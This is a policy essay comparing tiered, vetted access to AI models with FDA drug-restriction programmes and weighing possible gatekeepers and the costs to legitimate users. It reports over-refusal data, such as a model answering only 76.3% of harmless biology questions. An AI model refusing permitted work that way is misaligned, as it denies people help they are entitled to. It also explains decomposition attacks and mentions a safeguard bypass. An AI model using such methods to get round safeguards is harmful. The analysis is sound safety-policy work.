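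The last idea was untested in 2025, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since tried something close to it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They gave a language model separate small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. During training, text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the shared part of the model. The provider can then switch off a module for users who lack approval, so it does not have to catch forbidden answers.

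In a test on children's stories, the method kept chosen topics almost as well as separately trained models did, scoring 0.95 against 0.96. A score of 1 means the model performs as well as one trained on everything, and 0.95 means it matches that model after 95% of its training. Switched-off topics scored much lower, though one still reached 0.61. A model that had never seen that topic scored 0.65, which suggests that the other stories taught much of it. The same could happen with virology, which shares a lot with ordinary biology. Removal became more effective as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, but even the largest was far smaller than a leading model such as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion. An attacker with enough data could also restore part of what was missing.

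The final step is a graduated response. If the classifier is confident that a request is restricted, the system refuses and tells the user which credential would give them access. If the classifier is unsure, the system can write an answer, then log and review it before release. Repeated violations can bring tighter limits. The refusal message may be the most useful part of the design, because it gives honest users an alternative to rewording the question.

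### The 0.85% estimate

Wybitul points out that if a provider offers verification only for answers it would otherwise refuse, nobody loses access and some people gain it. The harder choice is whether to require credentials for knowledge that is now open to everyone. Wybitul estimated that a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. An earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries, so Wybitul thinks providers would probably accept the inconvenience.

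The figure comes from a public dataset of one million anonymised Claude Free and Pro conversations, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. Wybitul selected the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "genom", "immune" or "cell", excluded a few that would cause false matches, and added up their shares. A similar search for all biology gave 2.98%.

The method can overcount or undercount. "Cell" and "neuro" match plenty of biology that has nothing to do with pathogens, while a question about a virus would be missed if its topic were named for homework or travel. The data also exclude business customers and companies that build Claude into their own software, and these groups probably include many of the laboratories and drug firms that ask about pathogens most often.

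An average over all users is also a poor guide to how specialists are affected. If 8,500 conversations in a million touch on pathogens, a virologist may have them all day while an accountant may never have one. Biologists ran into this problem with Fable 5's first biology safeguards. A verified virologist would have to pass the check only once, so the burden depends mainly on who can get the credential. A certificate for handling pathogens would suit bench scientists, but an epidemiologist or a computational biologist, who may study the same virus for years without touching a sample, has no reason to hold one.

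### What to refuse to everyone

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have drawn more detailed boundaries. Fifteen experts wrote the 542 test questions in *BioTIER*, which fall into three sets:

- The 249 questions on avoiding catastrophe cover topics such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or getting round the screening of DNA orders. The researchers would have developers refuse these to everyone and remove the material from training data. The one exception is for specially vetted experts who test whether the removal worked.
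- The 149 questions on dual-use biomedical research cover topics such as general methods for engineering viruses. Verified scientists could ask them, with their institution's oversight.
- The 144 questions on related biology include high-level or widely known facts about risky topics. Models should always answer these.

The three sets resemble FDA's choices to refuse a drug, approve it with restrictions or approve it without them. Wybitul's illustration has no equivalent of refusal, since someone with the right certificate can access even its highest category. A category closed to everyone seems worthwhile because credentials can fail, and a leaked password matters less if no account can unlock the worst material.

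The SecureBio team ran the questions on 52 models between April and July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the two restricted sets, refusing 96.4% of the questions, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. Its mistakes clustered in harmless topics close to the boundary. A model can be strict without refusing so many harmless questions. Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro during the study, and the model's refusal rate on restricted questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, with hardly any effect on harmless ones. Experts can miss things too, since one catastrophe topic made up more than 40% of the restricted questions that the four strictest models wrongly answered. The test scores only whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer would work in a laboratory.

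The two schemes would probably disagree about the antibody question. Wybitul puts it in the highest category, but it is ordinary immunology, which the SecureBio team thinks models should always answer. The team tested questions one at a time, whereas Wybitul worries about what a person can do with the answers to many questions.

### A harmful project made of ordinary questions

In a decomposition attack, someone divides a project that a model would refuse to help with into questions that look harmless, then combines the answers. A person planning to rob a museum could ask how alarm sensors work, when security guards usually change shifts, how much a large frame weighs and how dealers check who owns a painting. An art student or a trainee guard might ask any of these. A classifier that checks each answer separately finds nothing wrong, because each answer is harmless on its own.

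Restricting access to the individual pieces would make the attack harder, but Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs. In those cases, restricting each additional piece inconveniences many honest people for a small gain in safety.

User tiers help if the provider uses them to connect each person's questions. A verified person finds it harder to spread a project over ten accounts, and a reviewer who sees six months of one person's questions may notice a pattern that no single question reveals. But the individual questions are ordinary, so they mostly belong to the open tier, where users may be anonymous. To connect them, the provider would have to identify everyone who asks routine questions and keep the records for as long as a project might last. Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days may be too short for that.

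Pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine, is easier to limit than AI use. US federal law caps how much one customer may buy in a day and in a month, and shops log each sale. Quantity separates innocent purchases from suspicious ones, so shops only have to add up grams. Questions to an AI model have no common unit, so a program or a person has to judge what a set of them is for. A verified scientist with a real project can also explain almost any combination of questions.

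An attacker can also take some of the questions to another provider, or avoid that effort by using a permissive open-weight model. One such model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 questions that the SecureBio team wanted models to refuse to the public. User tiers are therefore a partial defence at best. They protect most when a project needs at least one piece of information that few honest people ask for and that weaker models can't supply, because the provider can then check requests for it carefully and leave other requests alone.

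## Who could do the work of the doctor and the pharmacist

A limit that varies with the user works only if somebody can assess the user. A doctor and a pharmacist, neither of whom works for the manufacturer, do this for restricted drugs, but the developer of a restricted AI model usually does it alone.

### What makes a doctor a gatekeeper

Doctors train for years to learn when a drug helps and when it harms, and they can examine the patient before prescribing it. State boards license them, and a doctor who prescribes recklessly can lose that licence and with it the right to practise. This is a much heavier penalty than losing certification for one drug.

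Doctors owe a duty to the patient, which sometimes means refusing what the patient asks for. A patient can sue a doctor whose carelessness caused an injury. The manufacturer doesn't pay the doctor to prescribe. A dermatologist charges for the visit whether or not they prescribe isotretinoin, and federal law makes it a crime for a company to pay doctors to prescribe drugs that public insurance covers. Dishonest prescribers break these rules, but they risk prison and their careers.

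Pharmacists have a separate duty to question the prescription. Under federal rules on controlled drugs, a pharmacist shares responsibility with the doctor for ensuring that a prescription serves a legitimate medical purpose. Some state courts have gone further. In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), a Pennsylvania court ruled against a pharmacy that had dispensed a headache drug without questioning instructions that left out the maximum dose. Indiana's Supreme Court decided in 1994 that a pharmacist must stop refilling a prescription for a dangerous drug when the patient uses it up unreasonably fast. In 2002 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy should have warned a customer or phoned her doctor after its computer flagged her allergy and the pharmacist overrode the alert. The court expected the pharmacy only to act on what it already knew, not to investigate customers' medical histories.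 Courts in other states have required less of pharmacists.

American courts generally let a drug manufacturer meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, because the doctor stands between the manufacturer and the user. Lawyers call this the learned-intermediary doctrine. It rests on the assumption that the doctor weighs the risk for each patient, and courts have made exceptions where nobody does. In 1968 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a mass polio vaccination, where people lined up for a dose without a doctor's individual advice. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court refused to apply it to a contraceptive that the manufacturer had advertised directly to women.

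An AI developer that sells to individuals has no such intermediary. It would come closer if a hospital or a security firm decided who used the model and for what. Even then the doctrine would fit badly, because it deals with a patient who relied on a doctor's judgement, whereas the victim of a computer attack has not relied on anyone's. American courts have only begun to decide whether product liability law covers AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

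Carpenter and Ezell argue that FDA can leave much of what happens after a drug's approval to others because prescribers' professional standards and, less visibly, the threat of lawsuits control how the drug is used. Health insurers help too, since they normally pay only licensed providers and only for drugs on their lists. These institutions developed over most of a century, alongside the regulator and partly independently of it. Carpenter and Ezell find that the equivalent institutions for AI are still at an early stage, and they leave open which ones will develop. If they are right, a developer can copy a drug programme's enrolment forms in a few weeks but will still lack the people who make the forms effective.

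Five kinds of organisation already do part of this work for AI, or could. The table compares them with the doctor.

| Gatekeeper | Knowledge of the user | What it can lose | Duty to the people at risk | Income from saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Examines the patient | Licence to practise | To the patient, who can sue | Same fee for the visit either way |
| Developer | Sees requests, rarely the workplace | Customers and reputation | Unsettled in the courts | Sells the access |
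| Employer or university | Supervises the work | Funding, contracts | Varies with the field | Profits from the work |
| Professional body | Can test skills | Recognition by employers | In some ethics codes | Depends on members' fees |
| Cloud company | Sees accounts and bills | Customers and reputation | Unsettled in the courts | Sells the access |
| State | Sees threats, knows few applicants | Elections, court cases | To the public in general | None directly |

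### The developer

A developer knows its model better than anyone and can cut off a user within seconds. But it earns money from each customer it admits, and no outside body licenses the staff who decide whom to admit. Drug companies face a restraint that AI developers have mostly lacked. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company makes more from its newest products than from its old ones, so even a profitable company wants the good opinion of the regulator that will rule on its next drug.

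A developer can also gain by refusing access, as a drug manufacturer can. A company that wants to sell a generic version of a drug has to buy samples of the original, usually a few thousand doses, to show that its copy works the same way. For an ordinary drug, it buys them from a wholesaler. For a drug under restricted distribution, the wholesaler may supply only certified pharmacies, so the generic company has to ask the manufacturer, which has a reason to refuse because the generic would compete with its own drug.

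Several manufacturers refused to supply samples to generic companies, citing safety. Mylan, a generic drug company, sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that Celgene had used its safety programmes to withhold samples of thalidomide and lenalidomide. They settled in 2019. The REMS law already barred manufacturers from using the safe-use elements to block or delay generics, but gave generic companies no direct way to enforce the ban. By 2018 generic companies had complained to FDA about dozens of brands.

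Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act. A generic company that wants samples of a restricted drug must first show FDA that it will protect the people in its tests as well as the REMS would. Once FDA authorises it, the company can demand samples on ordinary commercial terms. If they don't arrive within 31 days, it can sue, and a court can order the sale and award up to the manufacturer's revenue from the drug during the delay. The Act also made it easier for generic companies to run their own comparable safety programmes instead of joining the original manufacturer's.

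AI developers have similar opportunities. A developer that sells its own security service could refuse rival security firms access to its top tier and call each refusal a safety decision. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has done this, but OpenAI doesn't explain failed verifications, so an outsider would struggle to tell. A developer could also restrict an independent evaluator's access because it dislikes the evaluator's findings.

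A rule modelled on the CREATES Act would suit both groups. A government agency would confirm that the applicant can handle the model safely, and the developer would then have to sell access on its usual terms or justify its refusal in court. The rule would not suit a rival AI developer, which could buy access to a restricted model and train its own model on the answers. Preventing that is a legitimate reason to refuse, whereas Congress wants generic companies to copy a drug once its patents expire.

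### The employer or the university

An employer can observe its employees' daily work, which a remote AI developer cannot, and it can dismiss them. Several schemes, including Know Your Scientist, rely on institutions for this reason.

Biology has the best existing arrangement. An American institution that receives federal money for research with engineered DNA must have the work reviewed by a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution. Someone with no stake in the project thus reads the plan before work starts, much as a pharmacist reads a prescription. An institution that ignores the rules can lose its funding. Private companies that take no federal money need not have such a committee, and the committees review laboratory work, not questions to an AI model.

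In cybersecurity, the employer usually has a direct interest in whether its staff get access. A penetration-testing firm earns its fee by getting into the client's systems, and the manager who approves access for its testers wants them to succeed. OpenAI's contract makes the firm pay for some misuse, but a firm with few assets has little to lose.

Data protection law has a model for making a person inside the organisation more independent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss or penalise that officer for doing the job. OpenAI already asks institutions in its biology programme to name someone who oversees use. If a developer's contract also protected that person from dismissal for refusing a colleague, the person would have some of the doctor's freedom to say no. A contract is weaker than a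 law, since the developer would have to find out about the dismissal and care enough to act.

### A professional body

Security professionals already have bodies that test skills and publish codes of conduct. ISC2, which awards the widely held CISSP certificate, puts protecting society first in its code of ethics and can withdraw the certificate from members who break the code. This duty to society is better suited to preventing AI misuse than a doctor's duty to the patient, because it covers people outside the transaction. However, the penalty is weaker because a security tester can keep working without the certificate, while a doctor who loses their licence must stop practising.

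Developers could make expulsion matter by requiring membership for their top access tiers and revoking the access of anyone the body expels. That would shut out skilled people who never joined, including self-taught researchers and many open-source maintainers, unless developers offered another route. Developers would also be relying heavily on an organisation that depends on its members' fees.

Finance offers a stronger example. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by the firms it oversees, that registers American stockbrokers and can bar them from the industry. A government agency supervises it and hears appeals against its decisions. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body. According to Lawfare, Bloomberg later reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in reviewing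 a version of the proposal. A podcast published by Lawfare discusses the merits of a body like FINRA and raises the problem that allies may not accept an American, industry-funded organisation as an international authority. The proposed body's name suggests it would deal with standards for AI models, so its role would have to be extended to cover the people who use them.

### The cloud company

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' AI models from their own data centres. A cloud company is in much the same position as a pharmacy because it is a separate business that supplies several makers' products. It could therefore notice what no single developer can see, such as a customer who lost access to one model and moved to another the next day. Its contracts and privacy promises may limit how closely it can monitor customers.

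A pharmacy, like a cloud company, earns more when its customers use more. Pharmacists still refuse bad prescriptions because the law gives them a personal duty and the state can take away their licences. Nobody at a cloud company has a comparable duty or a licence to lose. Legislators could create a narrow duty modelled on the Illinois allergy case. A cloud company that already held a serious warning about a customer, for example because a developer had barred the account for an attempted attack, would have to pause supply or ask the developer before selling that customer a similar model. It would not have to search for warnings.

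There is a little evidence that a cloud company will challenge a developer. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a product Amazon profits from. But Amazon also makes its own models, so it could benefit as a competitor from exposing the flaw. Pharmacies don't usually have this conflict of interest, because they don't usually make rivals to the drugs they question.

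### The state, from June to October 2026

The US government began acting as a gatekeeper in the summer of 2026. Officials were worried after Anthropic warned in the spring that its Mythos model could find software flaws that hackers might exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that there was "some truth" in the warning, although he blamed Anthropic's chief executive for alarming everybody.

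President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and to choose those partners together with the government. The president also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, which may include these models. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

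Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, which led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred even the company's own foreign employees from the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that by this standard almost no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the directive.

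Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reached the same view after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, some of them Chinese.

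On 26 June, two days after its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers at the administration's request. The administration had approved the customers, whom OpenAI did not name. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the company objected to making this kind of government approval "the long-term default". OpenAI had judged the model better at repairing flaws than at attacking systems, but it conceded that there might be risks it hadn't foreseen, especially if someone combined the model with other tools. On the same day, the government let Anthropic resume supplying Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were choosing the companies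 one by one without any law or oversight.

Commerce then lifted its controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). The government remained interested in who received the strongest models. In mid-July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could use new models, and one said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit approval for their partners (CNBC's report also appeared as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying that meetings and tests were voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts may be accurate in a sense, because a company that has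 just lost a product for almost three weeks may not feel free to decline a voluntary request.

### A list with unpublished criteria

The administration finished its framework for testing models in August. It planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption would spare small developers a review they could hardly afford, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, no gatekeeper can refuse anyone access to it.

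By 10 September the White House still hadn't released the framework, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Groups on the left and right were asking for it. Stan's (2026) *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* pointed out that mainly big companies had read it, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. That gives large companies a head start in meeting rules that their smaller competitors can't see.

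Customers had the same difficulty. Many companies wanted a place on the "trusted partner" list, which let them use the most advanced models before the public did. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the frustration of companies that couldn't learn the criteria. By contrast, a dermatologist who wants to prescribe isotretinoin can read every requirement on a public website.

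The government also tried to control other governments' access to the models. In late September the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

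Since October, Anthropic and the US government have jointly reviewed applicants for the company's most sensitive cybersecurity tier, but Anthropic sets the conditions for the other two tiers itself. This gives officials a narrower role than CNBC's sources had predicted.

### Whether the state makes a good gatekeeper

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the administration has created a disguised licensing system that is worse than an open one. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to particular risks, under congressional oversight. The White House published no standard or reasoning, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back. In Cato's view, this lets officials reward allies and punish critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) likewise describes the order as a compulsory approval regime that is called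 voluntary.

Cato opposes FDA-style approval of AI altogether, so its praise of FDA's procedure carries some weight. The government's best reply is that it could hardly spend months on a public consultation if officials believed hackers could turn Fable 5 into a weapon. But drug law also covers emergencies. The health secretary can suspend a drug's approval at once if the drug poses an imminent hazard, and must then promptly notify the manufacturer and offer it an expedited hearing. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. Commerce acted as quickly against Fable 5, but its letter gave Anthropic few specifics to rebut.

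Unlike the other candidates, the state gains nothing directly from sales, and it sees threats that companies can't. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, argue that developers design their programmes without access to classified intelligence, and that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem to have had too small a part in them. They want the government to negotiate access for these organisations, including access to cheaper models, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. Helping defenders obtain access would require much less secrecy from officials than deciding whom to refuse.

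Staffing would be a problem if the state did the everyday vetting. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves agencies' roles unclear. It also warns that storing sensitive information about models and threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

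State medical boards decide who may prescribe, investigate complaints and hold hearings, but they don't approve each prescription. An AI agency could work the same way by accrediting the organisations that vet users, which would take far fewer officials than judging each applicant.

### Vetted access in European and American rules

European rules mention vetted access but hardly regulate it. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most powerful models, the code lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safety measure, alongside filtering and widening access in stages. It sets no standard of evidence for vetting and gives people no right to appeal if a developer refuses them access.

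The code has stricter rules on access for independent evaluators. With some exceptions, developers that sign it agree to give enough evaluators free access to study a model's dangers, including access to versions with fewer safeguards, and to publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. Publishing the criteria takes a developer little effort. If developers also published their criteria for security firms and laboratories, applicants could see in advance which ones they did not meet.

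American bills mostly concern AI models rather than their users. The Congressional Research Service mentions one bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a draft that would set rules on transparency and security testing. According to the publication Transformer, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, including a revised bill from Trahan, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. These powers would replace improvised export controls with a procedure but would not settle who may refuse a customer and on what grounds.

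One of the three, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would give developers part of the liability that makes doctors careful. But the draft covers models that go wrong by themselves, and would not obviously help the victim of a customer's deliberate attack.

### What a refused applicant can do

A doctor who faces the loss of a licence receives written charges, can answer them at a hearing and can then go to court. Certification under a REMS comes with much less protection. The manufacturer decides, and the law gives the doctor no hearing before FDA. But the decision has few consequences, because the doctor can still prescribe other drugs and the patient can see another certified doctor. Anyone can also petition FDA to change the programme.

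| Decision | Reasons | Who hears an appeal | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| State board takes a doctor's licence | Written charges | The board, then a court | No practice in that state |
| Manufacturer removes a prescriber from a REMS | Set by the manufacturer's plan | The manufacturer | Other drugs; other doctors for the patient |
| OpenAI fails an applicant's identity check | None from support staff | Nobody; reapplying may not succeed | Ordinary models, other developers |
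| Anthropic turns down a cybersecurity application | Published general grounds | Anthropic, on a new application after seven days | A lower tier, if the applicant qualifies |
| US government leaves a company off its partner list | Criteria unpublished | The order creates no right to one | Models open to the public |

A developer is a private company and can normally choose its customers, so a researcher who is refused access has few grounds to sue other than unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct. The executive order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government. Even Anthropic had few formal options in June, because the main export control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A company can generally appeal to a senior Commerce Department official, and in practice Anthropic negotiated.

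Developers have one good reason to tell rejected applicants little, because an impostor who learns which document failed will bring a better one next time. Banks have the same problem, and are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported a suspicious transaction. A developer could give the applicant a general reason, such as doubt about the employer, and show the full file to an outside reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer would also see whether the developer kept refusing its competitors or the same kinds of people.

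The appeal has to be quick. A doctor who wins back a licence after a year can still practise for decades, but a defender who waits six months for access to a restricted model may find that anyone can download an equivalent by then. A review that takes more than a week or two would use up much of the time in which access is useful.

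## What restrictions cost legitimate users

An appeal helps only people who have been refused. Others lose access to a restricted product without being refused, because they give up on the form, their doctor or employer hasn't enrolled, or they never hear that they could apply. Drug programmes have existed long enough for researchers to find some of these people. In a few cases the government has loosened or ended the rules, so researchers can compare use before and after.

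### What doctors and patients describe

*Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* is based on interviews in 2016 and 2017 with 31 doctors who had each recently prescribed one of four restricted drugs. Natalizumab can lead to a brain infection. Riociguat, for high blood pressure in the lungs, can cause birth defects. Sodium oxybate, for narcolepsy, can dangerously slow breathing, and vigabatrin, for epilepsy, can damage sight.

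Most of the doctors thought the programmes changed little, because they would have given the same warnings and ordered the same tests anyway. They disagreed about how much work the programmes added. One natalizumab prescriber finished the forms in about a minute, while a vigabatrin prescriber thought they doubled the work for doctor and staff. Some found the oversight reassuring, and a riociguat prescriber admitted that without the monthly check the practice would probably be "a little slacker".

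Several doctors thought the programmes were most useful to colleagues who see the disease once or twice a year and could easily miss a warning. But those colleagues are also the most likely to give up. A gastroenterologist called enrolment a "non-starter" for an average colleague, who would send the patient to a university hospital instead. One sodium oxybate prescriber said that the hassle put off many sleep doctors and that this might be a good thing. It may be for patients who live near a specialist, but others may never get the drug.

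The researchers interviewed only doctors who had prescribed one of the drugs within two years, and 28 of the 31 worked at academic medical centres. The sample therefore left out doctors who had given up prescribing the drugs, and the view that the programmes change little comes mostly from doctors with enough staff to cope with the requirements.

Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation*, interviewed 63 patients and carers about the same drugs. Thirty-four had met obstacles unrelated to insurance, some slight and some serious. One patient could not get natalizumab infusions without changing doctors, because their doctor did not belong to the drug's programme. A riociguat patient needed almost a month to complete the forms and find a certified pharmacy. People taking sodium oxybate had to have an adult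 at home to sign for each delivery.

Most participants said the programme had either not affected their decision to take the drug or made them more comfortable with it. Fifteen found the requirements excessive, and 36 worried about giving health information to the manufacturer. Twenty believed the programme existed to benefit the manufacturer or the doctor. Everyone in this study had obtained the drug or cared for someone who had, so the 54% who reported obstacles all overcame them.

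Restrictions also exclude people who live far from a certified provider. Stanford Law School's *Availability of virtual prescribing to decrease access barriers for drugs* counts four facilities certified to give Lemtrada in Nebraska, a state of almost two million people. Sarpatwari and colleagues recommend that FDA make manufacturers report where certified providers are and recruit more in areas that lack them. The total number of certified providers would not show these gaps.

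### Isotretinoin after the changeover

The failure of iPLEDGE in December 2021 held up people who had already qualified. On 13 December the manufacturers moved everyone to a new system, which required pharmacists to obtain every authorisation through its website or contact centre and put patients into two new risk categories (FDA, 2021). Three weeks later, nearly two-thirds of respondents to a trade survey were still locked out (Dermatology Times, *Nearly Two-Thirds Still Locked Out of iPLEDGE*, 2022). The true share may have been lower, because people with a complaint are more likely to answer such a survey.

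*The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic and the iPLEDGE risk evaluation* (Beagles, Chung and Shih, 2025) tracked the share of isotretinoin prescriptions that the iPLEDGE programme delayed each month from January 2018 to October 2023. The share jumped by 5 percentage points when the programme switched to a new system, and had not clearly fallen 22 months later. The start of the pandemic had added only 2.6 points. The study has no comparison group, but the new system probably caused the increase, because it began at the switch and lasted so long.

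*Supplemental Material for The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Beagles, 2024) reports that delays rose by 6 points for patients who could become pregnant and by 3.9 points for those who could not. The second group faced no risk of the birth defects that the programme exists to prevent, so their delays had no safety benefit.

Some dermatologists avoid the programme by prescribing something else. *Equity Evaluation* cites a survey of 510 dermatologists in which about 30% said the paperwork had at some point kept them from prescribing isotretinoin to a patient with severe acne. It also cites earlier findings that men are more likely than women to receive the drug, although women make more visits for acne. The programme's requirements are far heavier for women who can become pregnant, but this may not explain the whole difference. Women can also take hormonal treatments that doctors rarely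 give to men, and a doctor may reasonably hesitate to prescribe isotretinoin to a patient who might conceive.

### Clozapine

FDA removed the clozapine programme more than three and a half years after it first suspended parts of it. Manufacturers launched a revised programme on 15 November 2021, and within days callers had overwhelmed its call centre. FDA then let pharmacists dispense without an authorisation and wholesalers ship without checking a pharmacy's enrolment, according to Citeline's *Clozapine REMS Program Paused After Problems With Re-Certification*. FDA relaxed enforcement further in November 2022, began a full re-evaluation in September 2023, and removed the programme on 13 June 2025, after 36 years of controls in one form or another.

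In the meantime, pharmacists used exceptions to supply the drug to 64,208 patients who had not met every condition, according to corrections that FDA (2024) made to its own briefing document. FDA deleted its original estimate that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. The number of exceptions still suggests that strict enforcement would have interrupted treatment for many patients. Interruptions are serious with clozapine because a patient who misses more than about two days normally has to start again at a low dose.

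The risk that clozapine will cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells is greatest in the first months and never disappears, so FDA (2025) still recommends regular blood tests. But with doctors now more aware of the danger, FDA judged that the label and a patient guide were enough. Its advisers had voted 14 to 1 that neither recording blood counts nor compulsory education was necessary (Healio, 2024). One of them, Sascha Dublin, hoped for ways to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, 2024). *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports that clinicians, patients and carers told the meeting of delays that led to hospital stays and, in some cases, suicide attempts. Their testimony shows that such harm occurred but not how often.

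Schizophrenia & Psychosis Action Alliance (2025) warned that even after the programme was removed, pharmacy chains and insurers might keep their old procedures, insurers could still limit quantities, and a pharmacy might not have the drug in stock. Doctors might also lose access to patients' past blood counts.

Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, studied the health records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New clozapine prescriptions averaged 9.86 per 10,000 patients a month before March 2025 and 14.99 afterwards. The rate climbed gradually over the year after FDA stopped requiring participation in the REMS, with no immediate jump.

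The increase suggests, at best, a slow and small recovery in clozapine use. The average number of new clozapine patients a month fell from 154 to 140. The rate rose because the number of people in the records who could have started the drug fell by about a third. If the people who disappeared from the records were mostly unlikely to start clozapine, the rate would have risen without any change in prescribing. The study also had no comparison group. About 7% of patients had a clozapine prescription in a given month after the change, compared with 6% before, although an estimated 20–30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from it.

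### Buprenorphine

Buprenorphine treats opioid addiction and prevents fatal overdoses. For about two decades, American clinicians who wanted to prescribe it for addiction needed a federal permission called the X-waiver, in addition to their ordinary licence to prescribe controlled drugs. Doctors had to take eight hours of training, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who became eligible after 2016, had to take 24. *At a Crossroads* also describes limits on patient numbers, which began at 30 in the first year and eventually rose to 275 for some clinicians.

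Critics thought the waiver required to prescribe buprenorphine kept doctors from treating addiction, so the government first relaxed it, dropping the training requirement in April 2021 for clinicians with no more than 30 patients. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* examined 33 hard-hit communities in four states. More clinicians obtained waivers in three of the states, but the number of clinicians prescribing the drug and the number of patients receiving it generally did not increase.

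The government abolished the waiver at the turn of 2023. University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* reports that more than 53,600 clinicians prescribed buprenorphine in December 2023, about 11,500 more than a year earlier. That was a 27% increase, but the number of patients rose by only about 2%, to around 845,000, according to Associated Press (2024). A later study summarised by This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) found that the average prescriber had fewer buprenorphine patients after the change. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* found no change in the state's total prescriptions that researchers could link to the end of the waiver.

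Other events may have hidden some of the benefit of ending the waiver. Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) notes that soon after the waiver ended, states resumed checking who still qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Medicaid pays for more buprenorphine than any other insurer. From 2018 to 2024, prescribing rose by 27.3% in states that widened Medicaid eligibility during those years and fell by 2.1% in states that never did. The waiver had also been only one of several barriers, and some states kept their own limits on who may prescribe.

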